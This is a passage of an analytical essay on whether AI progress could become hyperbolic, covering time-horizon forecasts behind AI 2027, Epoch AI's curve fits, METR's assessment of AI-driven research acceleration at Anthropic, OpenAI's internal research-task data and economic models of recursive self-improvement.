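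Felten's conclusion depends on this choice. Suppose machines had an Elo rating for designing other machines, and each doubling of a machine's intelligence added 60 points. If the speed of improvement is proportional to the rating, Felten is right and growth is barely faster than linear. If the speed is proportional to strength, it rises by about 41% with each doubling of intelligence, which is the power law with p = ½. At 120 points per doubling, p would be about 1 and growth would be exponential. At 180 points, p would be about 1.5 and there would be a vertical asymptote. In all three cases, if intelligence grew exponentially, ratings would rise in a straight line, as they did in chess.

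We therefore can't tell from the chess record whether machine design has explosive returns. We would need to know how much faster a better designer improves its successors, and the odds of winning a game don't measure that. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten himself warned that measuring intelligence to support claims such as "intelligence is increasing exponentially" is "fraught with complexity". The warning applies equally to the claim that intelligence is increasing linearly.

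### What a logarithm changes

Taking the logarithm of a measure can turn super-exponential growth into exponential growth, but it cannot remove an asymptote. The table shows how three kinds of growth look after we take the logarithm once and then again.

| Capability, A | log A | log(log A) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Linear | Slower than linear |
| Doubly exponential | Exponential | Linear |
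| Hyperbolic, with an asymptote in year ten | Asymptote in year ten | Asymptote in year ten |

If A passes every finite level before some date, so does its logarithm. Ord calls two measures "similar" when neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. If one has an asymptote, so does the other, at the same date. We therefore don't have to decide whether Elo or strength is the proper measure of chess skill to tell whether there is an asymptote, but we do to tell whether growth is super-exponential.

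The approach to the asymptote looks much gentler on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a program's strength follows the power law with p = 2 and has an asymptote ten years away. Its Elo rating rises by 400 points in the first nine years, another 400 in the next eleven months and another 400 in the 33 days after that, with each further 400 points taking a tenth as long as the last.

### When reliability reaches 100%

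Some changes of scale do create an asymptote. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, the average time a machine runs before something goes wrong. We can simplify it by counting tasks instead of hours. Suppose an AI system does 90% of its tasks correctly, and that share rises by one percentage point a year.

| Year | Tasks done correctly | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
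| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 95% | 20 |
| 8 | 98% | 50 |
| 9 | 99% | 100 |
| 9.9 | 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

The number of tasks per failure exactly follows the power law with p = 2. Yet the system has no feedback loop. Its reliability improves by the same amount every year until it stops making mistakes in year ten. So even a perfect fit to a hyperbola is not enough to show that AI is speeding up its own improvement.

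Ord compares this with a puzzle about black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained two singularities, one at the centre and one at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that the one at the event horizon is a coordinate singularity, which comes only from the coordinates in his equations and disappears in better ones. The one at the centre is an essential singularity, which no change of coordinates can remove. The infinite value in the table is a coordinate singularity, because it disappears when we measure the percentage of correct answers instead.

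The asymptote also depends on reliability reaching 100%. If the error rate halved every year, the number of tasks per failure would grow exponentially, doubling every year, but reliability would never reach 100%. Ord observes that many systems never become perfectly reliable, but it is possible for one to do so.

The final rise towards infinity may also add little value. In a 2018 post on the blog Freedom to Tinker, Felten used a simple model of error rates and found that a system's value changes mainly within one interval and very little before or after it. He thought the true benefits would probably be somewhat larger than the model suggested, since doing one task better can help with others.

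### Doublings that each take 10% less time

METR's time horizon can also become infinite. It is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A system that succeeded at least 80% of the time on tasks of every length would have an infinite 80% time horizon.

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used this measure in *Timelines Forecast* to predict when AI would surpass the best engineers at coding. They wrote the forecast to support *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about rapid AI progress. The best public model then had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, and their central estimate of its doubling time was 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% probability, and Jurkovic 40%, to a trend in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

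The doublings then take 4.5 months, 4.05 months, 3.6 months and so on. Infinitely many fit into 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months, ten times the length of the first. If the first took 4 months, the total would be 40. This growth follows the same power law as before, with a feedback exponent p of about 1.15. The table compares it with growth at a steady doubling time, counting 2,000 working hours as a year.

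| Time horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Months, if every doubling takes 4.5 | Months, if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 | 29 |
| 10 years | 16 | 73 | 37 |
| 1,000 years | 23 | 103 | 41 |
| 1 million years | 33 | 148 | 44 |
| Infinite | no limit | never | 45 |

Jurkovic's central estimate was that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months, while Lifland's was ten years. If every doubling takes the same time, AI reaches the second horizon more than two years after the first. If each doubling is faster than the last, the gap is about eight months, so the required horizon matters much less.

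These figures leave out any help that AI gives to AI research, because Lifland and Jurkovic added that separately. Their asymptote therefore comes from the assumption that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, not from recursive self-improvement. One reason they gave for this assumption was that METR had found a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025 but only about 3.5 months for the most recent part of that period, though from few data points. The other was that they thought going from one-month to two-month tasks is a smaller step for people than going from one-day to two-day tasks.

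### The dispute over the forecast

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a computational physicist who writes as titotal objected that the date of the asymptote does not depend on how capable AI is today. The time until the asymptote is the first doubling time divided by 0.1, whether the horizon starts at 15 minutes or a nanosecond. When a Reddit user ran the forecasters' simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the median date for superhuman coding was still 2035.

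*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, by the AI Futures Project, argues that a lower starting horizon should come with a longer doubling time. The ease of the next doubling depends on what AI can already do, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also move back along the same curve. This is a good answer. Getting from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds takes about 36 halvings. If each earlier doubling took correspondingly longer, the first would take about 16 years and the asymptote would come about 160 years later.

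Titotal's objection to the shape of the curve is more serious. METR's data at the time covered only 11 models, and two curves that titotal tried fitted it almost equally well. One used shrinking doubling times and predicted an infinite horizon by 2030. The other was super-exponential but had no asymptote, and predicted a horizon of a few months for the same date. Both had three adjustable parameters, so the data gave no good reason to prefer the curve with the asymptote.

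AI Futures Project agreed that many curves fit the data and that the recent speedup was weak evidence. Its case that each doubling will take less time than the last relies mainly on two other arguments. The first is that long projects depend on planning, dividing up the work and correcting mistakes, skills that carry over from one project to another. Short tasks depend more on specialised knowledge, which carries over less, so progress on long tasks should come more suddenly.

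The second argument starts from a claim by METR's researchers that an artificial general intelligence able to do everything expert humans can, at a given success rate, must have an infinite time horizon at that rate. If such a system ever exists, the trend must have an asymptote no later than the date it arrives. Titotal doubted that this made sense, because an infinite horizon, taken literally, involves a task that would take a person forever.

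Part of this disagreement is about what a long horizon means. If it means being able to solve intrinsically very difficult problems, there will probably always be harder ones, however intelligent AI becomes. If it means matching people on tasks that take them a long time, an infinite horizon requires only that AI succeed often enough at every length. Lifland, who wrote this part of the reply, imagines human programmers who work 100 times faster, so they can make 100 attempts in the time an ordinary programmer needs for one. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and they can recognise a success, they will succeed about 87% of the time.

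An AI could plausibly have an infinite horizon on METR's definition without being infinitely capable. Suppose a system's success rate falls as tasks get longer but levels off at 79%. Its 50% horizon is infinite, but its 80% horizon is finite. If a small improvement raises that level to 81%, its 80% horizon also becomes infinite, while its 90% horizon remains finite.

This also shows why the argument from the end does not establish the 10% rule. The horizon could double at a steady pace for years and then jump to infinity when the success rate on very long tasks crosses the threshold. Lifland accepts that growth could stay close to exponential until near the end but considers it less likely. He estimated how quickly doublings get easier and got a factor of about 0.93 per doubling when he compared the step from one hour to four hours with the step from one week to four weeks. He got about 0.7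 when he compared the step from one week to four weeks with the step from one year to four years. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 0.93 times as long as the one before, the asymptote is 64 months away. With a factor of 0.7, it is 15 months away.

Titotal's critique also uncovered a bug that had made the forecast about nine months too early. Fixing all the problems found by titotal and another critic moved Lifland's median date in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the original forecast and put full automation of coding three to five years later, mainly because it assumes less help from AI before then. It is still based on the view that the horizon trend "should eventually shoot to infinity", with a median factor of 0.92, but lets users choose an exponential trend instead.

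### What an infinite score would leave out

The forecasters track AI progress against effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in software. Their best guess is that the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, will rise in a straight line as effective compute grows exponentially. A system with enough effective compute to have an infinite time horizon would therefore still have a finite score on the index. If they are right, the infinite horizon is a coordinate singularity, an infinity that comes from the choice of measure.

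Ord reaches a similar conclusion. An infinite METR horizon would mean that a system could reliably do the kinds of computer work in the benchmark, however long the tasks take. It could still be poor at learning on the job, learning from few examples or being creative. Another system could be much more capable at the same kind of work, solving far harder problems with much less compute.

Models of a software explosion track software efficiency and assume that AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent, so Ord says they describe a "labour explosion". He regards them as something of a lower bound, since AI could also put some of its effort into becoming more intelligent. But even unlimited labour might leave AI below human level in fields where answers are hard to check.

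A time horizon is also a poor guide to whether the feedback loop can keep getting faster, because it measures the length of tasks an AI can complete, not the time needed to build the next generation of AI. Even if an AI had an infinite time horizon, training its successor might still take three months.

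## What measurements of AI progress show

By late 2026, researchers had almost five years of comparable test scores for AI systems, and several AI companies had released figures on how their own researchers use AI. The scores show that progress sped up after companies introduced reasoning models in 2024. It is much less clear whether the pace has kept rising since then, as it would have to if progress were approaching a vertical asymptote.

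### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most direct test of the curve's shape. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools

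A straight line on the time-horizon measure means exponential growth in the length of tasks, because Epoch AI had already taken the logarithm. A straight line on the ECI means much the same. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR has tested, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. The table shows what each curve implies for the time horizon.

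| Curve fitted to the score | Growth of the time horizon | Vertical asymptote |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Exponential | No |
| Separate lines for reasoning models and other models | Exponential, with a jump and a change of pace | No |
| Straight line with at most one bend | Exponential, with at most one change of pace | No |
| Line that steepens with the logarithm of time | Super-exponential | No |
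| Quadratic | Super-exponential | No |
| Power of time above 1 | Super-exponential | No |
| Exponential | Doubly exponential | No |
| Hyperbola | Singular | Yes |

Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later scores. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024, then added one model at a time and refitted the curves until it had used all the data. It mainly compared the curves by their average error over the six months after each fit. It also checked whether removing single models or short stretches of data changed which curve performed best.

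Progress had accelerated on every measure except WeirdML, where a single straight line predicted progress best. Across the other three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted progress best. Reasoning models had jumped ahead and then improved two to three times as fast. But several upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

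The winning curve has no asymptote, but this is only weak evidence against one. A hyperbola whose asymptote is several years away bends so little in six months that a gentler curve can match it. Epoch AI also had the benefit of hindsight when it used a pair of lines, since it already knew that reasoning models had changed the trend. A forecaster in mid-2024 would have had no reason to draw a second line.

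Epoch AI also tested only one kind of hyperbola. It applied the formula to the logarithm of the time horizon, which amounts to the growth law A(log A)², where A is the time horizon. The eight curves it tested did not include the one in the forecast behind *AI 2027*, which follows a power law and also has an asymptote.

The acceleration may also be narrower than it looks, because the measures that sped up mostly test programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies have concentrated their training. The acceleration might not appear in WeirdML scores because the benchmark's restrictions are unlike the conditions in which companies now train models. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, too little to be confident of finding a change.

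### The trends since then

If the ECI were following a hyperbola, its growth should have kept accelerating after reasoning models arrived. A Russian summary of OpenAI's figures, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives Epoch AI's estimate as 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The second rate is about 17% higher, but the two cover different models and periods, so the difference might not reflect any acceleration. So far this looks more like a change to a faster exponential than a hyperbola.

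Naam puts METR's 80% time horizon at a few seconds in early 2020 and four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. That is about 12 doublings, or one every six months on average.

These horizons are now hard to measure. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, evaluators need tasks long enough for it to fail and estimates of how long those tasks take skilled people. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 already had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. If a test has only five tasks longer than a day, one more success raises the success rate on them by 20 percentage points and can change the estimated horizon a lot. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

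This ceiling makes an asymptote harder to detect, because a hyperbola differs most from other curves in its later part. Some forecasters now estimate horizons from capability scores instead. Naam cites a chart in which Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal index to estimate the best models' horizon at 30 to 40 hours. Such estimates assume that the relationship between scores and horizons has not changed, so they cannot test whether horizons have begun to grow differently.

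### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Public scores can also miss a change that has begun inside a company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an investigation from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, along with data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code and spending on AI agents. METR also saw internal surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

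METR's main conclusion is that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace of progress on well-specified tasks, but this estimate is uncertain. The investigators disagreed among themselves, and METR would not be surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's finding that AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous writer, puts the new rate at 29 points a year, which would make the old rate about 15.

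METR's estimate of the speedup depends heavily on how it analyses the scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. That drop makes sense if part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. METR also warns that it may have overestimated the speedup because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow.

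A single jump could also explain much of the rise. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* listed several possible reasons for the model's high scores. The scores might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of compute for this model, an increase it could not keep repeating. The model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested that it was about five times as large.

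Anthropic's unreleased models make it less likely that progress jumped at Mythos without a lasting change in pace. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three of these models finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz thinks their scores rule out the view that only Mythos was exceptional and that progress otherwise continued at its old pace. When dprkay redrew METR's graph, a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before fitted quite well. The data therefore favour some lasting increase in pace, but it may be well short of a doubling.

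### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speedup. If Anthropic's pace of progress rose to 1.9 times its old level and AI supplied 80% of the increase, its pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old level.

Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think these could explain why it lasted. The public version omits most of the detailed reasoning behind the 80% figure. Naam also cites a finding by Garicano and Imas that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The two findings are compatible if much of the new spending paid for AI agents.

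Anthropic's employees report much larger gains in their own work. In informal polls, those using its best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the gain that staff had reported a few months earlier. In July, METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) made a more cautious estimate, starting from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Under several standard economic models, this implied that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' effective output. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good as the old, and others at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

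These figures can be used to estimate λ, which measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress. If labour really became 12 times as productive and the pace of progress rose 1.9-fold, λ would be about 0.26. But growth in training compute also raises AECI, and that growth did not speed up. If compute supplied half of the earlier progress, software progress must have sped up 2.8-fold to produce the overall 1.9-fold rise, and λ would be about 0.4.

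If λ is about 1.4, as Chan, Hinton, Bengio and their colleagues assume, 12 times as much effective labour would make software progress about 32 times as fast. METR found nothing close to that. Either the employees' figure greatly overstates their contribution to research, or extra labour speeds up progress much less than a λ of 1.4 implies, or both. For example, an employee who writes code 12 times as fast can still wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

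### The missing evidence

METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments, or data that would stop further progress in the following 12 months. This counts against the view that a shortage of compute is about to halt the acceleration. But METR was not confident in this finding, because its assessment of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. A year without a bottleneck is also weak evidence for an asymptote, which requires every delay to keep shrinking.

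METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, but outsiders can't check its analysis because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose which findings depended on redacted material. It warned that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so a reader with full access might reach a different conclusion.

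Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

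Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of capability progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told investors and the US securities regulator on 10 November that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based this judgement on its overall progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had said in its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model probably did not meet the threshold.

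METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic and METR disagree about whether the pace of progress has doubled. A company could meet this threshold and then keep progressing at a constant, faster pace.

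### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released in November, reports that agents completed 46% of everyday research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%.

We can turn these success rates into rough time horizons by assuming that each doubling of a task's length reduces the odds of success by a constant factor. A curve through the success rates at the two lengths gives the following horizons.

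| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, while the 80% horizon would take more than a year and a half to double. Agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The 80% figures are less certain because they come from extending the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the table. Naam also got about 16 minutes from OpenAI's more detailed data, after allowing for unclear requests and faulty tools. He puts Google's figure at about nine minutes.

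Naam calculates that estimates based on METR's tests and the ECI are 33 times too long for the work at OpenAI and 41 times too long for the work at Google. He concludes that benchmarks badly misrepresent AI's ability to do research, and that the gap is widening. This is good evidence that AI cannot yet take over most AI research, but weaker evidence about the shape of progress, because the answer depends so much on the success rate we choose.

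Part of the slow growth at 80% may have causes other than task length. If one task in ten fails because of a broken tool or an impossible request, an agent has to succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have given agents different tasks as the agents improved. If they now delegate harder work, the figures understate progress.

Agents' abilities also vary greatly by type of work. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run models. The researchers OpenAI asked said most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor still came from people, although some pretraining specialists had developed ideas together with an agent. OpenAI's earlier report *Research acceleration* (September 2026) warned that research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress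 would probably not keep up with measures such as code written.

OpenAI's survey also suggests a smaller gain than Anthropic's polls. Researchers said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's staff to keep their agents for three months. If a team with agents and 60% of its people is worth as much as a full team without agents, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. People may answer such questions carelessly, and OpenAI's researchers use different models from Anthropic's, but it would be surprising if the true gain were 1.7-fold at one company and 12-fold at the other.

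Some of the speedup may come from the spread of agents rather than from a feedback loop. Daily agent activity at OpenAI rose from 0.5 to 5.7 working days per researcher. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at October's public prices, 62% more than in September. This growth can speed up research for a while, but it must slow once the company has no more money or chips to devote to agents.

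### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out a test for whether AI can keep speeding up its own development. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if software efficiency grows at a faster percentage rate as its level rises, even when the number of researchers and the supply of compute stay fixed. They measure this with the total elasticity, the percentage by which the speed of software improvement rises when efficiency rises by 1%:

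total elasticity = direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on research)

The direct effect is how past discoveries change the difficulty of new ones. The product in brackets is the effect of the loop through AI. If a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.8%, and each 1% gain in capability speeds up research by 0.7%, the loop contributes 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. With a direct effect of 0.5, the total would be 1.06, just above the threshold of 1.

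Cunningham and colleagues then made a rough estimate using the ECI. For acceleration to sustain itself, each additional point has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimated that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. The feedback loop therefore has about 60% of the strength it needs, far more than the 10% to 20% in Naam's calculation. They also see signs that the gain per point is rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

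This is consistent with METR's finding that AI has roughly doubled the pace at Anthropic. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, but compute was still growing. More compute produces more capable models, which speed up research. If compute stopped growing, the same loop might be too weak to keep progress from slowing. The two results are also based on different evidence, and Cunningham and colleagues published theirs in September, before METR had finished its work.

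Even a loop well above the threshold might not lead to an asymptote. Cunningham and colleagues, who reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, note that elasticities can change as AI improves. A shortage of compute, data or human judgement could bring their total back below 1 after a burst of growth. Growth that follows the law A log A has no asymptote even without such a shortage, although its elasticity stays above 1 forever.

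They also distinguish capabilities that help AI improve its own algorithms from those useful in the wider economy. AI could improve faster and faster at tasks with clear scores while improving slowly at others. METR's data from Anthropic cannot rule this out, because AECI consists largely of tasks whose answers are easy to check.

### What a doubled pace can mean

Suppose that a company's index rose by 15 points a year until October 2025 and by 29 points over the following year, roughly as AECI did. Five very different histories could produce the same total:

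- **Jump:** the index jumps by 14 points, then returns to its old pace.
- **Faster line:** the index rises steadily at 29 points a year.
- **Exponential:** the pace itself doubles about every seven months.
- **Near hyperbola:** the index follows a hyperbola with an asymptote in late October 2027.
- **Distant hyperbola:** the index jumps by 10 points, then follows a hyperbola with an asymptote in July 2030.

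The table shows how many points the index gains in each half-year, with both jumps in the first half-year.

| History | October 2025 to April 2026 | April to October 2026 | October 2026 to April 2027 | April to October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 21.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Faster line | 14.5 | 14.5 | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Exponential | 10.3 | 18.7 | 34 | 62 |
| Near hyperbola | 9.9 | 19.1 | 53 | 788 |
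| Distant hyperbola | 18.4 | 10.6 | 13.9 | 18.9 |

The exponential and the near hyperbola differ by less than one point throughout the first year, so no existing measurement could distinguish them. The scores of two of Anthropic's internal models differed by more than that, 1.6 to 1.7 points, from those of public models of the same date, and dprkay suspects that each pair came from the same pretraining run.

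Another six months of scores would distinguish most of these histories. If each doubling of the time horizon still takes five points, the near hyperbola would produce more than ten doublings by April 2027, an increase of over a thousandfold. The exponential would produce about seven, the faster line three, and the jump one or two. But the distant hyperbola would look almost the same as the faster line over those six months, and even over the full year to October 2027 it would gain only about four points more. A steady trend next year could therefore rule out an imminent asymptote but not a later one.

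More test scores would help only if they came from tasks that the best models still often fail. OpenAI has called on other companies to publish how well their models predict unseen text after pretraining. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI proposed this as a measure for pacing development. Such figures would be harder to distort by training for particular benchmarks. But they could not show an infinity directly, because prediction error can't fall below zero.

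Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to report how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Researchers could use these figures to estimate whether progress would keep accelerating if compute and staff stopped growing, and to see whether agents' contribution keeps rising once every researcher uses as many agents as the company can supply.

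To distinguish hyperbolic growth with a distant asymptote from growth that is merely very fast, researchers would also need to know how long each round of improvement takes. The dates of new models don't measure this reliably. Anthropic finished three internal models within about four months, but if some of them share a pretraining run, they do not represent three complete rounds. To time a round, a company would have to record when it began using a model for research, when that work changed the training of a successor, and when the successor was ready to replace the model in research.
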